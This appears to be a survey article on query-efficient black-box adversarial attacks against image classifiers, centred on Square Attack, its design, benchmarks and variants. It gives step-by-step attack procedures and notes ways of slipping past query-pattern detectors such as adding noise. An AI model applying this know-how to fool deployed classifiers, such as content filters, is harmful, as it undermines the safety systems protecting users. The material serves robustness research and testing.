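# Query-efficient black-box attacks: Square Attack, transfer attacks and their combinations

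## Black-box attacks on classifiers and how queries are counted

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a machine-learning model give the wrong answer. Most research concerns image classifiers, which label pictures with words such as "bagel". The change can be too small for a person to see. A black-box attack finds such a change without access to the classifier's parameters. The attacker relies instead on the classifier's answers, or on a different model that behaves similarly. Researchers use these attacks to test how robust a classifier is, and they compare the attacks largely by how many answers each one needs.

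Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, give the usual formal definition. A classifier f takes an image x, written as d numbers between 0 and 1, and returns a score f_k(x) for each class k. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. If the classifier correctly puts x in class y, then an image x̂ is an adversarial example for x when

argmax_k f_k(x̂) ≠ y, ‖x̂ − x‖_p ≤ ε, and x̂ ∈ [0,1]^d.

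The first condition requires the classifier to make an error, the middle one limits the size of the perturbation to ε, and the last requires x̂ to be a valid image. In the ℓ∞ norm, ε caps the change to any single colour value. A common setting is ε = 0.05, which lets each value move by about 13 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. In the ℓ2 norm, ε caps the Euclidean length of the whole change, so the attacker can alter a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class, but a targeted attack has to produce a particular one, which is harder.

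With white-box access, the attacker has the model and can compute the gradient, which measures how the model's error responds to a small change in each colour value. The standard method, projected gradient descent, moves the image a little in the direction that raises the error, clips it back inside the bound and repeats. A few steps are often enough. With black-box access, the attacker can only send an image to the victim model and read the reply, and each exchange counts as one query.

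Black-box attacks differ in how much of the classifier's output the attacker sees. A score-based attack sees the scores of all classes. In the top-k setting, the attacker sees scores for only the few most likely classes, as with many commercial services. A decision-based attack sees only the predicted label. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, ran targeted attacks in all three settings against Inception v3, a network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. The median successful attack took 11,550 queries with all scores, 49,624 with only the top label and its score, and about 2.7 million with the label alone. Label-only attacks have since come to need far fewer queries, but Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, still put the number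 at up to tens of thousands.

### Why queries are scarce

Services charge for queries. In 2018 the image-recognition company Clarifai charged more than $2.40 per 1,000 predictions after the first 2,500, so an attack of a million queries cost about $2,400. Google Cloud's *Vision API Product Search pricing* lists the first 1,000 images a month as free and the next several million at $4.50 per 1,000. At those prices, 10,000 queries on one image would cost about $40, which indicates the scale of the expense, although the service matches product images rather than assigning general labels. Google Cloud also limits the service to 1,800 query requests a minute, so at one image per request, 10,000 queries take under six minutes and 2.7 million take 25 hours.

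Price and rate limits would not stop someone who wanted to change a single image with a few thousand queries. They start to matter when the attacker has many images to change or sees only labels, but detection can matter much sooner.

A query attack sends the victim many nearly identical images, which ordinary users rarely do. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) uses this pattern to detect attacks. It reduces each incoming image to a small set of hash values, which barely change when the image barely changes, and compares them with those of earlier queries. It flagged most attacks within the first two to six queries, although the attacks needed thousands to succeed. Boundary Attack, a decision-based method that starts from a different image, took longer to detect, but still fewer than 40 queries on average. When the defender rejected every flagged query, no attack succeeded.

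Attackers have since found ways around Blacklight, for instance by adding random noise to their queries so that the fingerprints no longer match. Lowering the threshold for a match catches these queries but also flags harmless ones, such as consecutive frames from a security camera. Lee and colleagues therefore also check how the scores change over time. Each query in an attack depends on the scores that earlier queries returned, so the scores follow a pattern that harmless similar queries do not produce. Against four query attacks, including Square Attack, their detector reached true-positive rates of up to 1.00 with a false-positive rate of at most 0.06. A false-positive rate of 0.06 might still be too high for a service with millions of honest users.

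Treating all queries as equal also ignores the risk of being caught. When a classifier is used to block bad content, each query it flags as bad may bring the attacker closer to throttling or a suspended account. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) therefore argue that a plain query count is an incomplete measure of an attack's efficiency. They reduced the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, though in some cases this took many more queries in total. Nearly all work on query efficiency still reports the plain count.

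### The margin loss

A score-based attack needs a number that shows whether the latest change helped. The usual choice is the margin loss, the score of the correct class minus the highest other score:

L = f_y(x̂) − max_{k≠y} f_k(x̂).

Suppose a classifier has three classes, with the correct one listed first. On the original image it returns scores of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, so the margin loss is 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50. If a change to the image moves the scores to 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, the loss falls to 0.30, which shows the attacker that the change helped. A decision-based attacker, who sees only the label, would see no difference because the label is still correct. If further changes move the scores to 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05, the loss is −0.05 and the attack has succeeded, because the second class now has the highest score.

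Some attacks use logarithms of the scores. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) adapted this form from a white-box attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, because a well-trained network often gives one class nearly all the probability. If the top two scores go from 0.998 and 0.001 to 0.996 and 0.002, the plain margin falls by only 0.003, while the difference of the logarithms falls by about 0.7, a much clearer signal. Both versions cross zero at the same point. For a targeted attack, the loss is the highest score among the other classes minus the score of the target class.

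### Transfer and query

A transfer attack uses gradients from one or more surrogate models instead of the victim. The attacker runs a white-box attack on the surrogates and sends the resulting image to the victim. Adversarial examples for one network often fool another, but the success rate varies greatly between pairs of models, and targeted examples transfer less well. In the first transfer attacks, the surrogate was trained on the victim's outputs, which takes many queries before the first image is ready, but the same surrogate can be reused for every later image. For ordinary photographs, an attacker can now usually download a suitable model. The attack may then need only one query, so a detector that looks for runs of similar images has nothing to compare.

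A query attack sends modified images to the victim and uses each reply to choose the next modification. Some methods estimate the gradient from the replies, while others, such as Square Attack, try random changes and keep those that lower the loss. Query attacks don't need a surrogate that resembles the victim, and their success rates on undefended models often approach 100% if the query budget (the maximum number of queries per image) is large enough. Hybrid attacks combine transfer and query attacks, either by using surrogates to find a starting point or promising directions, or by using the victim's replies to improve the surrogates.

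### Early attacks: estimating the gradient

The early score-based attacks tried to recover by queries the gradient that black-box access withholds. The textbook method is finite differences: raise one colour value by a small amount h, lower it by the same amount, and compare the two losses. For the i-th value, with e_i as the unit step in that value alone,

ĝ_i = [f(x + h·e_i) − f(x − h·e_i)] / 2h,

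where f is now the loss. Each value costs two queries. Inception v3 takes images of 299 × 299 pixels in three colours, or 268,203 values, so a single gradient costs 536,406 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients.

ZOO, short for zeroth-order optimization, estimates the slopes of only 128 values at each step, using two queries per value, and updates only those values. It searches a coarse grid of 32 × 32 pixels, scales the result up to full size, and can switch to finer grids later. With the coarse grid alone and at most 1,500 steps, Chen and colleagues changed the label of 88.9% of their ImageNet pictures, using up to 384,000 queries on each. In one deliberately hard case, they got a picture of a bagel classified as a grand piano, first succeeding at step 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries.

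NES, which uses natural evolution strategies, estimates the gradient along random directions instead of one pixel at a time. It queries the victim on the image with Gaussian noise added and with the same noise subtracted, then weights the noise by the difference in scores. The average over 25 such pairs, or 50 queries, serves as the gradient for one step. Fifty queries give only a very rough estimate of a gradient with 268,203 components, but a rough estimate can be enough. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018), which introduced the Bandits attack, reports that a one-step attack still fooled the classifier on more than 60% of images when it had the correct sign for a random 20% of the components and random signs for the rest.

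They also proved that NES is close to the best possible estimator if the gradient could be any vector. But image gradients are more predictable. Those at successive steps of an attack had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 (1 would mean the same direction), and neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients. Bandits therefore carries its estimate from one step to the next and estimates one value for each tile of pixels. In untargeted ℓ∞ attacks on Inception v3 with a budget of 10,000 queries, it failed on 4.6% of images, against 22.2% for NES, and its successful attacks averaged 1,117 queries, against 1,735 for NES.

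Each query still gives only about one piece of information about the gradient, the slope in one direction, and the attacker has to keep querying because the gradient changes as the image changes. Later attacks save queries mostly by guessing good directions in advance, using general knowledge about images and networks or a surrogate model.

### Success rates and query counts

The success rate is the share of attacked images on which the attack finds an adversarial example within the budget. Researchers normally attack only images that the victim classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the victim still classifies correctly after the attack. If a classifier gets 80 of 100 images right and an attack breaks 60 of those, the success rate is 75% and the robust accuracy is 20%. Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true value, since a better attack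 might break some of the remaining 20 images.

Papers also report the average and median number of queries, usually for successful attacks only, which can reverse a ranking. Suppose attack A breaks nine out of ten images with 10 queries each and fails on the tenth, while attack B breaks the same nine with 10 queries each and the tenth after 5,000. A's average is 10 and B's is 509, even though B broke every image A did and one more. If a failure counted as the full budget of 10,000 queries, A's average would be 1,009.

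When average query counts include only successful attacks, an attack that fails on hard images can look more efficient than it is. Under an ℓ2 bound on Inception v3, SimBA, a simple search along fixed directions, averaged 651 queries and Square Attack 1,100. But SimBA failed on 35.5% of images and Square Attack on 7.1%, so Square Attack's average included many hard images that SimBA's left out. When Andriushchenko and colleagues counted only the images that every attack in the comparison had broken, SimBA averaged 647 queries and Square Attack 352. Similarly, in the Bandits paper, a version of the attack without tiles averaged 1,781 queries, slightly more than NES, but only 1,214 on the images that NES had also broken.

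The median is less sensitive to a few very long searches, but it has the same bias. In the ℓ2 comparison, Square Attack's median was 385 queries over all its successes and 181 over the shared successes. An average query count is nearly useless without the failure rate. A fair comparison uses the same images for every attack or gives the success rate at several query budgets.

### What the attacker knows

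Query counts also depend on what the attacker had before the first query. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed 164 black-box attacks and sorted them by four things: whether the attacker can query the victim before the final attempt, how much each reply reveals, how closely the attacker's own data resemble the victim's training data, and whether the attacker has enough data to train a useful model. They treat downloaded models separately, because a model trained on the same data as the victim gives the attacker much of the benefit of having those data.

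Square Attack needs only the classifier's full scores. A hybrid attack also needs surrogate models, and the query count doesn't include the work of training them, so it may use fewer queries without being the better method. Suya and colleagues found papers that had compared a new attack with older ones that assumed less knowledge. When they gave one of the older attacks surrogate models too, the new attack's claimed advantage disappeared.

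An attacker will often have plenty of data that only partly resemble the victim's training data, such as ordinary photographs when the victim classifies medical scans. The survey found no attack designed for this situation. All the hybrid attacks it lists that use downloaded surrogates assume the surrogates were trained on essentially the same data as the victim, which is the most favourable case for these attacks.

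## Square Attack: random search without a surrogate model

Square Attack needs the victim's full scores but no surrogate model. Andriushchenko and colleagues built it on random search, an optimization method from 1963 that starts at some point, repeatedly tries a random change, and keeps the change only if it improves the result. How well this works depends on which random changes it tries, and most of Square Attack's design concerns how to choose them.

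### The ℓ∞ attack step by step

Take a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels in three colour channels, with ε = 0.05. The attack begins by laying vertical stripes, one pixel wide, over the whole picture. Within each stripe it moves each channel up or down by ε at random, which gives the stripe one of eight possible tints. The striped image is the first query. If the classifier already gets it wrong, the attack is over. Otherwise its margin loss becomes the value to beat, and the attack repeats these steps:

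1. Take the side length h for this step from a fixed schedule.
2. Choose a random position among all the places where an h × h square fits in the image.
3. For each colour channel, choose +2ε or −2ε at random and add it to every pixel of the square.
4. Clip every value so that it lies within ε of the original photograph and between 0 and 1. This is the projection step.
5. Send the image to the victim. If the margin loss is lower than the best so far, keep the new image, and otherwise go back to the old one. Stop when the loss falls below zero or the budget runs out.

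The amount 2ε is the width of a colour value's allowed range. Suppose ε is 0.05 and a pixel's red value is 0.40 in the original, so that it may lie between 0.35 and 0.45, and the stripes have put it at 0.45. Subtracting 0.10 takes it to 0.35. Adding 0.10 takes it to 0.55, and clipping brings it back to 0.45. Whatever the square held before, each channel in it ends up shifted from the original by a uniform +ε or −ε, except where a pixel is so dark or so bright that the limits of a valid image reduce the shift.

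Each step takes one query, compared with 50 for NES. A later square can also overwrite an earlier one, so the attack can reverse a bad choice. SimBA can't do this, because each of its changes is orthogonal to all the earlier ones. Its success rate stops rising once the perturbation has reached the bound. Parsimonious and SignHunter also shift blocks of pixels by ±ε, but they keep the blocks on a fixed grid. Square Attack can put a square anywhere, which for a side of 50 pixels means 30,625 positions with eight tints each.

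### How the squares shrink

The schedule has one free parameter, the initial value of p, which is the share of the image that a square covers. For an image w pixels wide, the side of the square is √(p·w²) rounded to the nearest whole number, so w = 224 and p = 0.05 give a side of 50 pixels. With a budget of 10,000 queries, the attack halves p at eight fixed points, and each halving divides the side by about 1.4.

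| Steps | Share of the image (p) | Side in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| up to 10 | 5% | 50 |
| 10 to 50 | 2.5% | 35 |
| 50 to 200 | 1.25% | 25 |
| 200 to 1,000 | 0.63% | 18 |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 0.31% | 13 |
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 0.16% | 9 |
| 4,000 to 6,000 | 0.08% | 6 |
| 6,000 to 8,000 | 0.04% | 4 |
| 8,000 to 10,000 | 0.02% | 3 |

The attack makes coarse changes with large squares early on and refines the result with smaller ones, much as gradient methods shorten their steps over time. For a smaller budget, it compresses the schedule in proportion, so with 1,000 queries the first halving comes after a single step.

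The starting value of p matters little. On ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, Andriushchenko and colleagues tried ten values from 0.0125 to 0.4. The attack succeeded on every image with each value, using fewer than 140 queries on average. This is useful in practice because tuning p on the victim model would take extra queries.

### The ℓ2 attack

Under an ℓ∞ bound, the attack can change one square without regard to the rest of the image. An ℓ2 bound limits the combined size of all the changes, so once the perturbation reaches the bound, a larger change in one place requires a smaller change elsewhere. The ℓ2 version therefore picks two windows of equal size at random, erases the perturbation in the second, and uses the freed norm to make a larger change in the first.

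Suppose that in one colour channel the perturbation has length 1.2 in the first window and 0.9 in the second, and that the windows don't overlap. The squared lengths add up to 1.44 + 0.81 = 2.25, so moving the second window's allowance to the first lets the first hold a perturbation of length 1.5 without changing the total. If earlier clipping to the valid range left some of the allowance unused, the attack divides that part equally among the channels and uses it too. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that the full perturbation has length exactly ε after every such update, before clipping.

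The attack fills the first window with a mixture of its old perturbation and a new pattern with a random sign. The pattern has two halves of opposite sign, each strongest at its centre and fading outwards. This shape imitates ℓ2 perturbations, which are known to tend to change a few pixels a lot and the others only slightly. The attack starts from a 5 × 5 tiling of the same pattern instead of stripes, and uses p = 0.1, so the first windows on a 224-pixel image are 71 pixels wide.

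### Reasons for the design

The ℓ∞ version only tries perturbations that push every colour value to one end of its allowed range. These perturbations are the corners of a cube that has one dimension per colour value and contains all the allowed perturbations. Successful ℓ∞ perturbations usually lie at or near a corner, as the work on the Parsimonious attack had already observed. Keeping to the corners leaves two options per colour value, but the cube for a 224×224 colour image still has 2 to the power of 150,528 corners, so the attack also needs a way to choose which values to change together.

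The argument for changing square regions is based on how convolutional networks process images. The first layer slides small filters, each an s × s grid of weights, over the image and computes a weighted sum at every position. If the attacker changes some pixels by at most ε, the output at one position can change by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights that fall on changed pixels. This limit is highest where the filter lies entirely inside the changed region. An attacker who can change only k pixels and doesn't know the weights should therefore choose the shape that contains the most complete s × s windows.

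Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that the k-pixel shape containing the most complete filter windows is a square, or as close to a square as k pixels allow. With 36 pixels and 3 × 3 filters, a 6 × 6 square contains 16 complete windows, a 4 × 9 rectangle contains 14, a 3 × 12 rectangle contains 10, and a strip two pixels wide contains none.

The argument is only suggestive, because it gives an upper limit on the first layer's response and doesn't cover the classifier's final scores. A uniform shift also reaches that limit only when all of a filter's weights have the same sign. An edge-detecting filter whose weights sum to zero responds only to the border of a uniform square.

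Square Attack shifts all the pixels of a square equally because image gradients tend to be similar across neighbouring pixels, a regularity that Bandits also exploits. If the gradient is constant over a 50 × 50 square, 2,500 equal shifts all push the loss in the same direction. If the shifts had independent random signs, most would cancel, and their net effect would typically match that of about 50 equal shifts.

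### What the convergence result covers

Andriushchenko and colleagues also prove that random search of this general kind converges. Write g for the loss, x_t for the image after t steps and δ_t for the random update at step t. The updates must average to zero, and they must meet two conditions for some constants C and C̃ and a step size γ_t:

E‖δ_t‖² ≤ γ_t² C, and E|⟨δ_t, v⟩| ≥ C̃ γ_t ‖v‖ for every direction v.

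The first keeps the updates from being too large. The second requires them to overlap, on average, with any direction the gradient might take. If g is smooth, with L as the limit on how fast its gradient changes, then after T steps of size γ/√T

min_t E‖∇g(x_t)‖ ≤ (2 / (γ C̃ √T)) · (g(x₀) − E g(x_{T+1}) + γ² C L / 2).

The right-hand side shrinks as T grows, so the search eventually comes close to a point where the gradient is zero. Such a point need not be an adversarial example, since the classifier can still be right at a local minimum. The result also leaves out the bound ε and the clipping.

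Square Attack's sampling distribution fails the second condition. Take a square of side 2 and let v be a checkerboard of +1 and −1. Wherever the square lands, it covers two +1s and two −1s, so a uniform shift has zero inner product with v. (The formula printed in the proof is (−1)^{kl}, which doesn't cancel in this way; the checkerboard is (−1)^{k+l}.) The second condition does hold for the variant that the theorem covers, which draws a separate random sign for every pixel in the square and colour channel. This variant needs about twice as many queries as Square Attack, so the practical case for Square Attack itself rests on experiments.

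### Which parts of the design save queries

In their ablation study, Andriushchenko and colleagues changed one element of the ℓ∞ attack at a time and tested each variant against ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images. Every variant fooled the network on all the images it had originally classified correctly, so the variants' averages cover the same images.

| Pixels changed at each step | Random signs | Start | Average queries | Median queries |
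|---|---|---|---|---|
| scattered | one per pixel and channel | stripes | 401 | 48 |
| scattered | one per channel | stripes | 339 | 53 |
| square | one per pixel and channel | stripes | 153 | 15 |
| rectangle | one per channel | stripes | 93 | 16 |
| square | one per channel | random | 91 | 26 |
| square | one per channel | stripes | 73 | 11 |

Grouping the changed pixels together reduces the average number of queries the most, from 401 to 153. Using one sign per channel then reduces it to 73. Sharing a single sign across all three channels is worse, at 129, because the attack can then only brighten or darken a patch, not tint it.

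Rectangles of random proportions need 93 queries, so most of the benefit comes from the patch being compact and only a little from it being exactly square. Vertical stripes matter most for the easy images, cutting the median from 26 to 11 queries but the average only from 91 to 73. Horizontal stripes average 83. The Square Attack paper reports that convolutional networks are unusually sensitive to vertical stripes, but its argument about filters doesn't explain why.

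In the ℓ2 version, the starting perturbation hardly matters. The average number of queries ranges from 616 to 696 across four starting perturbations, but rises to 1,050 if the signs inside the pattern are random.

### Results on ImageNet

The main test used 1,000 ImageNet images, a budget of 10,000 queries and ε = 0.05. SignHunter came closest to Square Attack in average number of queries. It flips the sign of the perturbation in large blocks, keeps the flips that help and then moves on to smaller blocks.

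| Victim | Measure | Bandits | SignHunter | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | average queries | 957 | 471 | 197 |
| Inception v3 | median queries | 218 | 95 | 24 |
| Inception v3 | failure rate | 3.4% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| ResNet-50 | average queries | 727 | 129 | 73 |
| ResNet-50 | median queries | 136 | 39 | 11 |
| ResNet-50 | failure rate | 1.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| VGG-16-BN | average queries | 394 | 95 | 31 |
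| VGG-16-BN | median queries | 36 | 43 | 1 |
| VGG-16-BN | failure rate | 2.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

SignHunter needed between 1.8 and 3 times as many queries as Square Attack. The median of 1 query on VGG-16-BN means the stripes alone fooled that network on at least half the pictures. The result is also stable across random seeds, with ten runs on ResNet-50 averaging 72 queries with a standard deviation of 2.

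The figures for Bandits are better than those in the original Bandits paper. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that the Bandits code selected test images without the preprocessing the networks require, and corrected this before running the comparison.

All these counts depend heavily on ε. At 0.05 the perturbation is visible, but Andriushchenko and colleagues describe it as imperceptible at 4/255, which is less than a third as large. At 4/255, Square Attack's averages rose to 1,013, 652 and 424 queries, a ninefold increase on ResNet-50, and it failed on 5.4% of images against Inception v3.

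Under an ℓ2 bound of 5, Square Attack failed on 7.1% of images on Inception v3, 0.7% on ResNet-50 and 0.8% on VGG-16-BN, against 9.8%, 6.8% and 10.2% for Bandits. SimBA averaged slightly fewer queries than Square Attack on ResNet-50 (582 against 616), but it failed on 12.7% of the images. On the images where every attack succeeded, Square Attack averaged 287 queries on ResNet-50 and 217 on VGG-16-BN, against 563 and 421 for SimBA. It needed about half as many queries as SimBA on both models, as it did on Inception v3.

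### Gradient masking

A classifier masks its gradients when adversarial examples exist near an image but the gradient there gives little help in finding them. The loss may be almost flat around the image, or so jagged that the slope at one point doesn't predict the slope a short distance away. Projected gradient descent then stalls or wanders, and a tester may wrongly conclude that the classifier is robust. Black-box attacks that estimate the gradient from small differences in the scores can fail in the same way, because they recover the same misleading slope.

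Square Attack shifts a whole patch by up to 2ε, queries the model for the new scores and checks whether the loss is lower. Because it doesn't estimate a gradient, a loss that is flat or jagged on a small scale doesn't mislead it, provided that shifts of this size still change the scores.

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on a network for MNIST handwritten digits. Its developers had used adversarial training (training on adversarial examples) to make it resist ℓ∞ perturbations. They attacked it under an ℓ2 bound instead, a setting in which gradient masking was already known to make projected gradient descent (PGD) fail. The table gives the robust accuracy after each attack, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

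| Attack | ε = 2.0 | ε = 2.5 | ε = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, one start | 79.6% | 69.2% | 57.6% |
| PGD, 100 random restarts | 59.8% | 36.0% | 12.7% |
| SignHunter | 95.9% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| SimBA | 87.6% | 75.8% | 58.1% |
| Bandits | 80.1% | 32.4% | 12.5% |
| Square Attack | 16.7% | 2.4% | 0.6% |

At ε = 2.5, the network withstands PGD with 100 restarts on 36.0% of images. One run of Square Attack with at most 10,000 queries per image lowers this upper bound on the network's robustness to 2.4%. The large gain from restarts is also a warning sign, since PGD needs few of them when the gradients are informative.

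SignHunter does badly for a different reason. To stay inside the ℓ2 bound, it changes every pixel by the same small amount, ε/√d, which here is 2.5/28 or about 0.09, and the network had already learned to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel.

The defences clean logit pairing and logit squeezing give similar results, and breaking them with PGD had taken up to 10,000 restarts. On the MNIST network with logit squeezing, PGD left 70.6% robust accuracy with one start and 5.0% with 10,000 restarts, while a single run of Square Attack left 2.6%. On the corresponding network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, PGD with 100 restarts did better than Square Attack, leaving 1.7% robust accuracy compared with 7.2%.

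Square Attack is less useful where gradients are informative. Against an MNIST network with standard adversarial training, tested under the same ℓ∞ bound used in training, it left 88.25% robust accuracy, compared with 88.13% for the best white-box attack. That result took 50 runs of 20,000 queries, or up to a million queries per image, which is feasible for developers testing their own model but hardly for an outside attacker. AutoAttack, a widely used suite for measuring robustness, includes Square Attack alongside gradient-based attacks for this kind of testing.

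### Independent comparisons

Later researchers have closely reproduced the main figures. Wang (2022), in *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis*, repeated the ℓ∞ test on the same three networks and got averages of 217, 78 and 31 queries. Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, measured 221 on Inception v3. Results for competing attacks vary more. Wang's average for Bandits on Inception v3 was 1,339 queries, with an 8.4% failure rate.

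Wang also looked for easy improvements. Changing two squares per step instead of one raised the average number of queries on Inception v3 from 218 to 225, and changing 16 raised it to 431. A slightly different set of halving points saved a few queries on ResNet-50 but added 18 on Inception v3. Hand-tuning the schedule therefore gains little, though a learned schedule may do better.

*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) is the broadest comparison. It ran 29 query attacks, 16 of them score-based, with common settings, including a tighter ℓ∞ bound of 0.03. Square Attack was the best of the random-search attacks, and SignHunter was the best of those that estimate gradients. Hybrid attacks, led by MCG, did better overall, but they had the advantage of surrogate models. Suya and colleagues found that even a simple combination, which uses Square Attack only on the images that a transfer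 attack fails to break, improves on Square Attack alone.

Square Attack compares less favourably at small query budgets. *Superpixel Attack* (Oe, Yamamura and colleagues, 2025) tested surrogate-free attacks on 19 ImageNet models, nearly all adversarially trained, at ε = 4/255. With 100 queries, SignHunter beat Square Attack on all 19. With 1,000 queries, Square Attack beat SignHunter on all 19, but Parsimonious was now ahead of Square Attack on 16 of them, usually by less than one percentage point. In the original Square Attack paper, the attack outperformed its competitors even at a few hundred queries, but on normally trained networks and with a perturbation three times as large. The ranking evidently depends on the perturbation bound, the query budget and the model attacked.

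Oe and colleagues also proposed replacing the squares with superpixels, which are compact patches of similar colour that follow the outlines in the picture. With 1,000 queries, their attack beat every competitor on all 19 models, by an average of 2.1 percentage points over the best of them. They found that patches work best when they are compact and uniform in colour. This fits the ablation study, in which compactness gave most of the gain, and suggests that the square was more a convenient choice than an optimal one.

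### Where Square Attack is weak

The stripes and the argument for squares both assume a convolutional network. Vision transformers, which came later, split the image into patches and relate them without sliding filters over the image. Krone and colleagues found that Square Attack needed a median of 102 queries on one of these, ViT-B/16, against 31 on Inception v3. Their own attack, which uses the victim's earlier outputs to learn which perturbations are promising, had a median of 79 on ViT-B/16. They conclude that the stripes suit transformers badly. That is plausible, but they didn't test Square Attack on the transformer with a different initialization. Square Attack still had the lower average on ViT-B/16, 204 queries against 311, and succeeded on 99.9% of the images.

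In the same experiments, Square Attack needed more queries than the learning attack on difficult images, averaging 2,779 against 2,069 on the hardest 5% for Inception v3. Square Attack uses nothing from a rejected query except the fact that it failed, and on an image that takes thousands of queries, most are rejected. The learning attack stores every reply but needs much more computation between queries.

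Square Attack also does not minimize the perturbation, and it uses nearly the whole allowance from the first query on. In *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (2025), it succeeded on all 100 selected images from each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A slower, general-purpose method made much smaller changes but succeeded on fewer of the ImageNet images. An attacker who wants the least visible change would have to run Square Attack repeatedly with smaller and smaller bounds.

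Laboratory query counts may also make all such attacks look more efficient than they are. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that black-box attacks work less well against commercial cloud services than research papers suggest, and attributes the difference to common mistakes in measuring efficiency.

Targeted attacks are the hardest case. In *RobustBlack* (2024), a study of black-box attacks on defended models, one of the listed shortcomings is that random search may be inefficient at them compared with methods that follow gradients. The evidence is mixed, and depends on the norm. Andriushchenko and colleagues first had to change the loss. The targeted margin loss depends on the target class's strongest rival at the moment. With 1,000 classes that rival keeps changing, and the authors suspect that changes aimed at one rival cancel those aimed at another. They therefore used the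 cross-entropy loss, which involves all the scores at once:

L = −f_t(x̂) + log Σ_i exp(f_i(x̂)),

where t is the target class. They also used smaller squares, starting at 1% of the image.

On Inception v3, with an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05 and a budget of 100,000 queries, the targeted version of Square Attack reached a randomly chosen target class on every image. It averaged 4,584 queries, the fewest among attacks without surrogates. The next-best attack averaged 6,662, SignHunter 8,814 and Bandits 25,341. However, the targeted version needed 23 times as many queries as the untargeted attack on the same network.

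The ℓ2 version did worse, failing on 33.5% of 200 images with a limit of 60,000 queries per image, while Bandits failed on 24.5% and SimBA on 25.5%. Its average of 19,794 queries was the lowest of the three, but that average excludes the images on which it failed.

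## Variants of Square Attack: learned schedules, other constraints and less feedback

Andriushchenko and colleagues set most of Square Attack by hand, including the rate at which the squares shrink. They also assumed a bound on the size of the whole perturbation and a victim model that returns all its class scores. Other researchers have since changed each of these. The shrinking schedule depends on the query budget, which an attacker may not know in advance.

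### A schedule tied to the budget

The original schedule halves p, the share of the image that a square covers, at fixed fractions of the query budget, so the squares shrink ten times as fast with 500 queries as with 5,000. For the AutoAttack robustness test suite, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, gave Square Attack 5,000 queries per image and a starting p of 0.8. They kept the halving points meant for 10,000 queries, so the last two halvings, at 6,000 and 8,000 queries, never happen.

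For the 32 × 32 images of CIFAR-10, where the original schedule starts at p = 0.3 by default, the rules give these side lengths in pixels:

| Query | Original, budget 500 | Original, budget 5,000 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6 | 9 | 20 |
| 150 | 3 | 6 | 14 |
| 450 | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| 1,500 | – | 3 | 7 |
| 4,500 | – | 1 | 4 |

An attacker who plans for 500 queries is changing single pixels by query 450 and would gain little from continuing. One who plans for 5,000 but has to stop at 500 has tried almost no small changes. Developers testing their own model can choose the budget, but someone whose account may be blocked at any moment can't.

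Yatsura, Metzen and Hein (2021), in *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks*, compared AutoAttack's schedule with the original one on 16 CIFAR-10 classifiers trained for robustness, with an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255. At 500 queries, AutoAttack's schedule was stronger on all 16, lowering robust accuracy by 0.2 to 2.1 percentage points more. At 5,000 queries, the budget AutoAttack uses, the original schedule was stronger on all 16, by 0.1 to 2.8 points.

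On two robust ImageNet models, however, AutoAttack's schedule did better at every budget, and by more than five points at 500 queries. This qualifies the earlier finding that the starting value of p hardly matters, which came from an undefended network that the attack always fooled.

### Meta Square Attack

Meta Square Attack, by Yatsura and colleagues, replaces the fixed schedule with two small neural networks called controllers. One chooses the side length of the next square and the other chooses its color. Each has two hidden layers of ten units. The position of the square is still random, and the attack still starts from vertical stripes.

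The size controller receives two numbers. One is the query number t, rescaled as log₂(t/5000 + 1). The other is a running average of recent successes,

R_t = γ·R_{t−1} + (1 − γ)·r_t / 0.25,

where r_t is 1 if the latest square improved the loss and 0 if it didn't, and γ sets how quickly old results fade. If about one square in four has been succeeding, R_t is close to 1. The tint controller scores each of the eight tints from the query number and that tint's own success rate. The attack then draws a tint at random according to the scores, with a minimum probability for each so that it never stops trying any of them.

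Training the controllers requires white-box access to one model. Yatsura and colleagues used a ResNet18, a fairly small convolutional network that they had adversarially trained on CIFAR-10. They chose it because an attacker could easily train a similar one. They trained the controllers with 1,000-query attacks on 1,000 images.

Ideally, training would maximize the model's loss at the end of the attack. But the final loss depends on a thousand random proposals, each accepted or rejected, and a gradient computed through all of them would be extremely noisy and could vanish or explode. Yatsura and colleagues therefore used a greedy objective. For each image, the gradient for the controllers' weights ω is

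g = (1/T) Σ_t ∇_ω L(Π(ξ_t + δ_{t+1})).

Here T is the number of queries, ξ_t is the perturbation after t queries, δ_{t+1} is the next proposed square, and Π is the projection back into the allowed range. L is a loss that the attack tries to raise, so it has the opposite sign to the margin loss. Each term treats ξ_t as a constant, so the controllers learn to make the next square as damaging as possible, and training doesn't reward a square that only helps later. Yatsura and colleagues acknowledge this bias but say the method works reasonably well in practice.

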